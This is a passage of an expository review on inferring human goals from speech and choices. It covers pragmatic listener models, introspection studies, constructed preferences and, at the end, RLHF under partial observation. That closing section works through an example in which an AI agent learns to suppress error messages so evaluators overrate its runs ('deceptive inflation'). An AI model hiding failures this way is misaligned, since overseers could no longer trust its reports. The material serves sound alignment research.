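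They then generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the best flight under the inferred weights was also the best under the true weights. Picking at random would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Action-centred | 52.8% |
| Description only | 57.8% |
| Combined | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

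The combined model beat the action-centred one by 6.3 points, which is good evidence that wording reveals preferences that the chosen flight does not. It beat the description-only model by only 1.3 points, though the difference was statistically significant. Comparing an utterance with its alternatives seems to have mattered more. Lin and colleagues tried versions that inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely the customer was to choose those words over others, and these scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The full model used short utterances from the training data as the alternatives, which is one practical way to decide what else a person might have said.

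The description helped most early in a game, because customers tended to mention their strongest preferences. They then repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight supplied some evidence about all eight features. A model that always chose correctly between relying on the description and relying on the flight would have scored 62.9%. But the right choice is hard to tell from the words, since a customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may be using the name to identify the flight.

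These figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the test games were the 91 with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. But the method's neural networks used BERT, an early language model, and picked out the right flight from a request only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues left out the rounds in which the networks had picked the wrong flight, the combined model's lead over the description-only model after six utterances grew to 6 points. Newer language models would probably make this mistake less often.

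### Instructions, descriptions and how far to generalise

Lin and colleagues used a fixed balance between pointing to an action and describing a preference. Sumers and colleagues tried to explain that balance with a model in which what people say depends on how long the listener will have to act alone.

In their task, a guide knows what mushrooms are worth and a tourist doesn't. The nine kinds of mushroom differ in colour and texture, and each patch contains three. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description that puts a value on one feature, such as "spotted is +1". A literal tourist who hears an instruction takes that mushroom if the patch has it and picks at random if it doesn't. A literal tourist who hears a description changes only his estimate of that feature's value.

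The speaker's horizon, H, is the number of patches that the tourist will visit, counting the one in view. The guide chooses words by their utility:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the reward that the tourist can expect in this patch, and U_future is the average over all the patches he might come to. With H = 1 only the present counts, and with H = 4 the future has three quarters of the weight. This speaker tries to improve the listener's choices, whereas the standard RSA speaker tries to improve the listener's beliefs. In simulations, guides with short horizons mostly gave instructions and guides with long horizons gave descriptions.

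A listener who knows H can infer the guide's values from the guide's words. If he gets H wrong, he may do worse than if he had not tried. In an earlier paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), Sumers and colleagues simulated a guide who considered only the patch in view and a listener who assumed a longer horizon. The listener earned less in other patches than a literal listener would have. He treated "Take the spotted red mushroom" as advice for every patch, when it may have meant only that the other two mushrooms in view were worse.

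Their remedy is to treat the horizon as unknown and infer it along with the values:

L₁(θ | u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | θ, H) P(H) P(θ)

The sum runs over possible horizons. An instruction suggests a short horizon and a description a longer one, so the form of the sentence helps the listener decide how far to generalise. In the simulations, this made the inferences more cautious and avoided the loss.

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to be the guide. After exclusions they had 99 participants and 2,772 utterances, which the participants chose from menus for tourists visiting one, two or four patches. As the model predicted, participants favoured instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for the others. The listeners earned these average rewards over all possible patches:

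| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

Assuming H = 4 did much less harm here than in the simulations, presumably because many of these tourists had several patches to visit. A listener who inferred the horizon did very slightly better than one who knew it. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people depart from the theory even when the experimenter sets the horizon. The advantage reversed when the listener started from what he had inferred and then learned from 25 mushrooms of his own.

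The average combines very different results for the two kinds of utterance. On the 1,203 instructions, the pragmatic listener that inferred H earned 0.42 more than the literal one. On the 1,569 descriptions, it earned 0.07 less. The gain on instructions is partly due to a weak baseline, since the literal listener ignores an instruction wherever the named mushroom is missing. The loss on descriptions is more worrying for anyone who wants to learn goals from statements. The model expects guides to exaggerate if this would improve the tourist's choices, for instance by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1. Participants almost always gave the true value, so the pragmatic listener, which partly disbelieved them, did slightly worse than the literal listener, which took them at their word.

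### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is trying to teach it or that she isn't, when it can't tell which is true. They studied demonstrations, where the person shows the robot what to do. In their example, the robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A "literal" person is only trying to reach her destination, so if grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either route. A "pedagogic" person, who is trying to teach, would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

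Suppose the robot starts at even odds and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes she is literal, it gives a probability of 0.67 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it is certain. When she was in fact just walking home, the second robot has made the forgetful-traveller mistake in its most extreme form. (Milli and Dragan's literal robot still compares what the person did with what she might have done. It resembles the listener with α near 0 more than it resembles L₀.)

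They proved a general ranking. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share. H₀ is the literal person and R₀ is the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is the pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each step follows from a definition. R₁ is the best robot for H₁, H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and R₀ is the best robot for H₀. So on any task, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes they are not.

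The ranking alone doesn't settle which robot to build, because it orders the outcomes without measuring how much each mistake loses. Suppose the four payoffs, in order, are 10, 5, 4 and 3. Treating a teacher as literal then loses 5 points compared with the right assumption, while treating a literal person as a teacher loses only 1. If half of all people teach, the robot that assumes teaching scores higher on average. To choose between the robots, a builder needs to know the sizes of these losses and what fraction of people teach, which the theorem doesn't provide.

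The evidence from people supports the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations by 60 participants in a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that its score would add to their bonus. With participants who weren't teaching, the literal robot inferred the dangerous colours more accurately. It also did slightly better with those who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

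One reason is that people who set out to teach don't do it consistently. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the participants in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

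A more accurate model of the person didn't help, and Milli and Dragan prove that a speaker model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about their goals. Their small example can be restated with flights. Three of nine travellers want only a cheap flight; two of them say "stops are fine" and one says "cheap". The other six want a cheap and direct flight; two of them say "cheap" and four say "direct". The most accurate speaker model gives "cheap" a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a listener with an even prior stays at 50/50 after hearing it. A less accurate model, in which travellers who want a direct flight say "cheap" 2/3 of the time, gives a probability of 0.67 that the traveller wants a direct flight. That happens to be right, since two of the three travellers who said "cheap" wanted one.

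The less accurate model gives the better inference here because its error cancels an error in the prior, which should have favoured direct flights by two to one. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give 0.67. A builder therefore can't assume that improving only the speaker model will improve the inferences.

It is unclear how far this carries over to words, since speech is a more natural way to teach than walking across a grid. In the mushroom experiment, where people used words, every pragmatic listener beat the literal one on average. But the loss on plain descriptions fits Milli and Dragan's warning. A sensible compromise is to infer how the person is speaking along with what she wants, as Sumers and colleagues did with the horizon.

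### Pragmatic inference with language models

In the models so far, somebody had to write down the possible goals, the possible statements and which statements are true of which goals. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), which compares methods for recognising what people intend by their instructions, identifies this dependence on hand-specified goals as the reason Bayesian methods have been hard to apply to open-ended language. Language models can now supply much of what had to be written by hand.

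In CLIPS, a system described in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, the speaker model is a language model that scores how likely an instruction would be under each plan the person might have. The system combines these scores with the person's observed actions. *Where and What* (2026) does something similar for a recommendation system that talks with its users. For each item, it compares how likely the user's side of the conversation would be if she liked the item and if she disliked it. The paper adds this step on the grounds that language models often struggle to separate subtle preferences from the surface of a conversation.

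A language model can also propose the goals. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) used one to suggest why someone might be asking a question, and compared its suggestions with those of 35 people. In 42% of their answers, people named a specific goal, such as getting the item for a friend. Another 35% were just about getting the item, and 17% were about learning what was available. The language model also produced specific goals, but was less likely to mention social ones and more likely to mention things like dietary restrictions. These differences matter because Bayes' rule can't give any probability to a goal missing from the list.

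It is less clear whether the RSA calculation adds anything when a capable language model does the interpreting. The best evidence that it does comes from Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. They asked three models what someone means by saying that a kettle cost $10,000. People take this as a complaint about the price. Their version of RSA accounts for this by allowing that the speaker may want to convey the price, her feelings about it, or both. The listener infers that aim along with the meaning. People also exaggerate when they state goals, as when a traveller says she would pay anything for a direct flight.

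The models tended to take the numbers literally, even though they had a good idea of what kettles cost. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three ways of using them, by how closely the results correlated with human interpretations:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Shown an example of RSA-style reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
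| RSA calculation on the model's own estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the language model estimated how common each price is, how people feel about it and how likely a speaker is to say each number, and a separate program did the Bayesian arithmetic. Most of the necessary knowledge was evidently in the models, but they failed to apply it. The comparison favours RSA a little, because Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted two parameters of the calculation to the human data. An example with reasoning only about typical prices also worked better than the full RSA-style example for all three models, so the models' errors may not have come from missing people's aims in speaking.

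All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may already account for what a speaker could have said instead. If they do, the outside calculation would count the same evidence twice and give too much weight to a traveller's silence about stops.

Another approach is to train the reasoning into the model. *PragReST* (2026) trains a language model on practice material it generates itself, teaching it to compare what the speaker said with what they could have said instead. This shifted the model's preferences from literal readings towards the intended ones. Training without that comparison also helped, so some of the benefit comes from practice with implied meanings in general.

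RSA also relies on a language model to predict what a speaker would say. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models, especially open-weight ones, are worse at producing an appropriate utterance than at judging whether one is appropriate. On one of its tasks, the small model Mistral-7B was right 2% of the time as a speaker and over 30% as a listener. Several models did well in both roles, and larger and proprietary models showed a different pattern. Scoring a given sentence may also be easier than composing one. Still, a builder who uses a small model to supply P(u | θ) should test it as a speaker first.

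None of this solves the problem of the forgetful traveller. In the building task in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, language models mostly kept to a contextual reading even after feedback had counted against it. But they were, appropriately, less certain about incomplete instructions from speakers who meant their words literally than about those from speakers who relied on context, even where their choices stayed the same. A system that acts on its best guess gets no benefit from this difference in confidence, but one that asks a question when its confidence is low might.

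### The speaker these models assume

All of these models assume that the speaker knows her goal and wants the listener to understand it. The literal listener assumes that her statement is true of her goal, the action-centred listener that she knows which flight is best for her, and the pragmatic listener that she chose her words to be informative. None of them allows for people who do not know their own goals, or for someone who seeks approval by saying she wants to exercise more.

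The experiments could hardly have tested this assumption. Lin and colleagues gave their customers a list of weights and paid a bonus for successful bookings. Participants in the mushroom task could open a window showing the value of every feature, and were told to be as helpful as they could. Milli and Dragan's participants knew which tiles were dangerous. The results therefore show how people word a goal when they already know it and have a reason to share it. When a traveller booking her own holiday asks for a "cheap" flight, she may not have decided anything else about what she wants, such as how much she minds a stop in Frankfurt.

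## Allowing for goals that people misreport or have not settled

A client may sincerely and clearly tell a letting agent that quiet matters most to her, yet still choose flats by the size of the kitchen. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know the reasons for their choices. Anyone who builds a speaker model has to make some assumption about this, even if it is only that people's reports are right.

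### Stockings and detergent

The best-known case for doubting people's accounts of their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it.

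They also had 81 students memorise pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenters later asked for the name of a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

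Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice mostly work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than looking inward. If that is right, an outsider with the same everyday theories should explain the choice equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions.

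For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' correlation was slightly higher, at 0.98. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they show no such pattern.) For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about the same.

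These results should worry anyone who asks people for their reasons, but they have limits. Each correlation compares group averages over only five details, so it can't show how well any one reader knew her own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reassessment of the stocking study, objects that knowing what caused a decision is different from introspecting on the decision itself.

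The more important limit for inferring goals is that the study tested whether shoppers knew how position on the table affected their choice, not whether they knew their goals. A shopper who is wrong about why she picked the right-hand pair may still be right that she wants sheer stockings, since she couldn't act on that wish when choosing among four identical pairs. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. An agent who took their findings seriously would therefore trust "I like this flat" more than "I like it because it's quiet".

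### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to separate people's choices from the reasons they give for them. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had made that choice.

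Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to catch than switches between similar ones. Participants caught more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but still no more than 27% at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

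The participants explained the choices they hadn't made with as much feeling, detail and certainty as the ones they had. Some of their reasons could only apply to the photo they were holding, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. They also gave reasons that only fit their original choice, such as a smile when the face in the new photo was solemn, so they still remembered something of what they had chosen.

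The experiment is strong evidence that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make. A listener therefore can't use fluency or confidence to pick out the true reasons. The experiment doesn't show how often people invent reasons for choices that haven't been tampered with. Politeness could explain some of the participants' silence about the swap, although Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out participants simply being afraid to speak up. The stakes were also low. The choice of face had no lasting consequences for participants, whereas a client who gets the keys to the wrong flat will presumably say so.

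A system that learns from conversation could cause a version of this by accident. If it records the wrong flat as a client's favourite and asks what she likes about it, she may give a good reason, and the system will count her answer as evidence that its record is correct. Such questions are still worth asking. Lund University's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), from the same research group, calls self-reports about choice "an indispensable foundation" for research in the humanities and social sciences. It would help to know how accurate these reports are when no one is deceiving the people who give them.

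### One hundred choices between homes

The most thorough measurement is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). It reports five studies with 1,144 people after exclusions, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched someone else choose. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, laid out in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

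Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Morris and colleagues separately estimated these weights by finding the ones that best explained the 100 choices, then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones.

They also asked how participants had turned weights into choices. A person might add up all nine attributes in proportion to their weights, or take one or more of three shortcuts: going by a single attribute, treating each attribute as either counting or not, or noting only which home was better on each attribute, not by how much. These options combine into six possible methods.

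| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported their whole method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People evidently knew a good deal about which factors had mattered to them, and less about how they had combined those factors. They also knew more than outsiders could work out from their choices. Each of the 421 observers saw all 100 choices made by one participant and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. The participants did better even though they got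 no bonus for accuracy, and they were also more likely to name the right method.

Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. Most underestimated the correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The average prediction for the share of people who would report their method correctly was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

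The homes studies probably overstate people's self-knowledge. About half of the participants used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a correlation of 1. The third row of the table shows that this isn't the whole explanation, but the task was easy in other ways too. Participants saw all nine attributes listed in every choice, while a real client has to think of "quiet" for herself. The instructions told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and participants described choices they had just made. A client usually tells an agent what she wants before she has seen any flats, and the studies didn't test predictions of that kind.

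A correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale. If someone reports weights of 0.8 for quiet and 0.4 for rent, but her choices fit weights of 0.4 and 0.2, her reported weights are in the right proportion but twice as large as the fitted ones. Reported and fitted weights differed by an average of 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Morris and colleagues judge the accuracy of people's reports by comparing them with their choices. If someone hurries through her choices and bases them on kitchens, then says she cares most about quiet, her report counts as an error, even though it may be a better guide to what she wants than her choices are. Their studies show that people often know how they chose, but concluding that people know their goals requires a further normative assumption.

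Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested several possible predictors of accuracy, including reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and questionnaires on which people rate their self-insight, but none of them predicted it. A client's assurance that she knows her own mind is therefore weak evidence that she does.

### Why the older and newer findings differ

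The findings differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. Hardly anyone thinks of an item's place on a table or a memorised word pair as a reason for choosing. People deliberately weigh the size of a home, and in these studies they could see it on the screen. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that reports would be accurate when the real influences were noticeable and plausible, so the high correlations alone don't refute them.

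The observers' results do count against Nisbett and Wilson. They knew of older studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists reported their own weights with some success. They attributed this to professional training and proposed checking, as a control, whether a stockbroker described his own weights any more accurately than another stockbroker's. They suspected that he might not. Morris and colleagues in effect ran a version of that control under conditions that favored the observers, who saw every choice and had money at stake.

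Scoring has also changed. Studies of reported weights in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes in proportion to their weights, but only 40% of the participants in the newer studies did so. If someone chooses by rent alone and says so, she can look confused to a researcher whose model assumes she weighed everything. Morris and colleagues think this assumption probably distorted the earlier results.

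The researchers do not claim to have proved introspection, because people might know their weights from memories of earlier house-hunting rather than from watching themselves decide. This distinction matters for theories of the mind but not much for inferring goals, because a report is useful if it contains information the listener lacks, wherever the speaker got it.

### How far to believe a report

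A builder can turn all this into a speaker model by treating a reported weight as the true weight plus an error. Let θ now be the weight a client really gives to quiet, and u the weight she reports. Suppose that true weights vary around a group mean m with variance τ², that errors vary around zero with variance σ², and that both follow a bell curve. P(u | θ) is then a bell curve centred on θ, and Bayes' rule gives this best estimate of θ:

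estimate = m + r · (u − m), where r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The reliability of the report, r, is the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences between people. If r is 1, the listener believes the report completely, and if r is 0, the listener ignores it and uses the group mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each report towards the group mean.

Say a client reports 0.8 for quiet, the average client's true weight is 0.3, and the reliability is 0.5 (an illustrative figure). The estimate is 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.55. With a reliability of 0.9 it would be 0.75, and with 0.2 it would be 0.40.

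Shrinkage can change what the agent does. Suppose the same client reports 0.7 for low rent, where the average is 0.6 and reports have a reliability of 0.8. The agent's estimate for low rent is then 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.68. Although she said that quiet mattered more to her than rent, the agent should now conclude that rent probably matters more, because her claim about quiet is both further from the average and less reliable.

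Under this model, the reliability r is the square of the correlation between reports and true weights. That correlation must be across people for a single attribute, so that it shows whether a client who reports caring more about quiet than her neighbour really does. The 0.57 from Morris and colleagues should not be squared to give an r of 0.32, because their correlations are across nine attributes within one person and show whether a client ranks quiet correctly against rent.

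Asking the client twice helps only if her errors in the two answers are independent. Two reports of 0.8 then have a joint reliability of 0.67, and the estimate rises to 0.63. If she has a lasting but mistaken view of herself, she will repeat the error, and the estimate should stay at 0.55. A researcher can't tell these cases apart from consistent answers alone. Measuring accuracy requires independent evidence of the true weights, usually people's choices, which a later section combines with what they say.

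The formula also doesn't correct errors that everybody shares. If all clients overstate their interest in quiet by 0.2, their reports average 0.5 even though the true mean is 0.3. The agent then has to measure the client's report against 0.5, which gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.45.

Discounting what people say also serves unusual people badly. If a client accurately reports a weight of 0.8, the agent still acts on 0.55. That is the right average for everyone who says 0.8, but it is wrong for her. Accuracy varies so much between people, and nobody yet knows how to predict it, so an agent that assumes the same reliability for everyone will discount self-aware people too heavily and believe others too readily. A builder can at least set different reliabilities for different kinds of statement, such as a higher one for whether somebody likes a flat than for her explanation of why.

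### When there is no settled goal behind the words

Shrinkage assumes that θ existed before anyone asked about it. A traveller who has never thought about a stop in Frankfurt may have no true weight for her report to differ from. She may form a preference only when a question or a choice requires one.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects much of the evidence that people do this. People favour a medical treatment more when its description gives the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. They express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them, and their answers also change with the wording and order of survey questions. Choosing can also change a preference, since people often come to value what they picked more and what they rejected less. This happens mostly when their preferences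 were already weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting preferences is itself an intervention.

Rating and choosing also differ in how much weight people give each attribute. Lee and Hare (2021) analysed six sets of data in which people evaluated snack foods and also chose between them. Models that let the importance of each attribute vary between the two tasks accounted better for people's choices, how long they took and how confident they felt than models that kept it the same.

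In an invented example, a client scores flat A at 9 for quiet and 4 for cheapness, and flat B at 4 and 8. When she rates flats one at a time, she gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and cheapness 0.4, so A gets 7.0 and B gets 5.6. When she chooses between flats side by side, her weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so A gets 5.5 and B gets 6.8. An agent who averages the two sets of weights gets 6.25 for A and 6.20 for B, and wrongly concludes that she hardly minds which she gets. She clearly prefers A when she rates the flats separately and B when she compares them.

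Consistent answers don't prove that a goal was settled in advance. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, an economics lecture at MIT, covers such work under the name "coherent arbitrariness", the idea that something irrelevant can set a person's first valuation and her other valuations then fit sensibly around it. A listener who checked only whether her answers were consistent would not notice that the first one was arbitrary.

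People also cannot always report that a preference is new. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell, who had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they were writing by choice moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

It is hard to tell an unsettled goal from a settled one that people report badly. If a client's answers vary randomly around the same average however the agent asks the question, ordinary error is a good explanation. If the average shifts with the form of the question, the client may be making up her mind as she goes, or she may have a fixed goal that each form distorts in its own way. Her answers fit both explanations, which is the same problem the impossibility theorem describes. The snack experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and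 people may have firmer views about where they live than about snacks.

Some preferences are more settled than others, though. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, ranging from momentary wants to values that last for years. A client may be sure that she wants to live near her elderly mother but have no view about balconies until the agent mentions one. The builder of a speaker model could give statements about settled preferences a high reliability, and treat answers like the one about balconies as evidence only of what she would say to that question in that setting. The builder would then need to store the question along with the answer.

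### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that satisfying people's preferences is the wrong aim for most AI systems. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a model that records only the preferences leaves out the reasons and values behind them. Adding noise to a model of rational choice doesn't recover that information, whether people are choosing actions or words.

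They also object to the reward function itself. It gives every outcome a number, which implies that, of any two outcomes, either one is better for a person or they are equally good. But some values may have no common scale. For example, a client might be torn between a flat near her mother and a flat near her work. If she thought them equally good, £10 off the rent of either one would decide the matter. It probably wouldn't, and giving each flat a single number can't represent her indecision.

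Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. The client may have different preferences when she rates flats than when she chooses one, and a system could match either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the norms for a good assistant. The researchers would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

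One reply is that a system must still act on some estimate of what a person wants. The letting agent has to show the client something this afternoon. To follow a norm of being a good agent, he has to find flats that suit her, and he can't do that without guessing what suits her. Even if he shows her a bit of everything, he is guessing that she would rather see a range than have him narrow it down.

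The reply is sound, but the estimate doesn't have to be a single number for each flat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to representations that allow for incomplete preferences, including ranges. Suppose the agent concludes that quiet is worth between £50 and £200 a month to the client, and that she has no more definite view. If the quiet flat costs £30 a month more, he can recommend it, and if it costs £250 more, he can recommend the other one. At £100 more he can't recommend either, and a good agent would explain the difference and leave the decision to her. Further questions can narrow the range only by getting her to make up her mind, even though it looks like ordinary uncertainty.

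How he asks his questions will then affect what she ends up wanting. An agent with many expensive, quiet flats to fill could start by asking how well she slept last night, and then fully satisfy a preference he had helped to create. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge a system by how it influences preferences as they form, including whether people endorse the result on reflection. That endorsement would be hard to check by asking people. Those in Bem and McConnell's experiment would presumably have endorsed their new opinions, since they thought they had always held them.

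## Allowing for false beliefs and motives for speaking

A client who has a settled goal and knows exactly what it is can still mislead a letting agent. She may have a false belief about the flat. If she views it on a Sunday, when the building site next door is silent, she may say "this one's good" because she wrongly thinks the flat is quiet. Or she may have a reason to say something other than what she thinks, like the client who was shy about money. A speaker model can allow for both false beliefs and motives for speaking, but it needs a separate term for each.

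### Ratings of what people think happened

The most exact work on false beliefs concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of runs, where a run is everything the system did in one attempt at a task. A program infers the value of each run from their choices, and the system then learns to produce runs with high values. If people see the whole of each run and choose with the kind of random error that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough comparisons determine the value of every run, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which run is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people see only part of each run.

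Write G(s) for the true value of a run s, and o for what the evaluator sees of it. She forms a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each run that could have looked like that. Her choices then reflect the value she expects:

G_obs(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

Ordinary RLHF treats this number as the value of what really happened.

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also discard any error messages by adding a few characters to its command. Lang and colleagues leave the penalty for a hidden failure open; suppose it is another 5 points. Let h be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure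 when only the driver appears in the log.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | The log mentions | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| installs CUDA | 11 | driver and CUDA | 11 |
| stops | 1 | driver | 1 − 10h |
| fails to install CUDA and shows the error | −4 | driver and error | −4 |
| fails to install CUDA and hides the error | −9 | driver | 1 − 10h |

If h is 0.2, a log that mentions only the driver is worth −1 to her. A hidden failure then looks better to her than a visible one, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. With this penalty, that happens whenever h is below 0.5.

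Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. At h = 0.6, she scores the short log at −5, so hiding errors no longer benefits the agent. But suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in five. An honest attempt is then worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. Stopping produces the same short log, however, which she still scores at −5. Training therefore favours the attempt, which is worth two points less on average than stopping but doesn't look like a hidden failure.

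Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors deceptive inflation, which means that the learned policy looks better than the best policy because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. "Deceptive" here means that the system regularly produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth; it doesn't imply intention. They call the needless attempt overjustification, which means that a policy gives up real value to reduce the evaluator's underestimates. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

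They prove that whenever partial views lead RLHF to prefer a worse policy to the best one, at least one of these two failures must occur. The theorem assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the evaluator. For any policy, its apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

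### Giving the evaluator's beliefs their own model

The natural correction is to include B in the observation model and look for the values that would produce the evaluator's choices given what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they had specified. The corrected version found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case had not determined the values.

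The failure occurred in the CUDA example, where the builder had a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs but still could not recover what she wanted. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent added the characters that hide errors, so the builder can infer from her choices only an average of the values she places on the two cases. A reward function that gives a very high reward to successful installations with errors hidden fits her choices perfectly, and an agent that maximised it would hide its failures too.

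It is also unrealistic to suppose that people hold probabilities over every possible sequence of computer commands. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that an evaluator thinks in features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. Their human belief model has four parts: a list of features, a rule for how strongly each feature is really present in a run, a rule for how strongly the evaluator believes it is present given what she saw, and any limits the builder can place on what she might value. If w_i is the weight she gives to feature i, f_i its true strength and b_i its believed strength, then:

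true value = Σ_i w_i f_i
her score = Σ_i w_i b_i

The weights are the same in both lines, so a builder who knows the beliefs can work out the weights from her scores and apply them to the facts.

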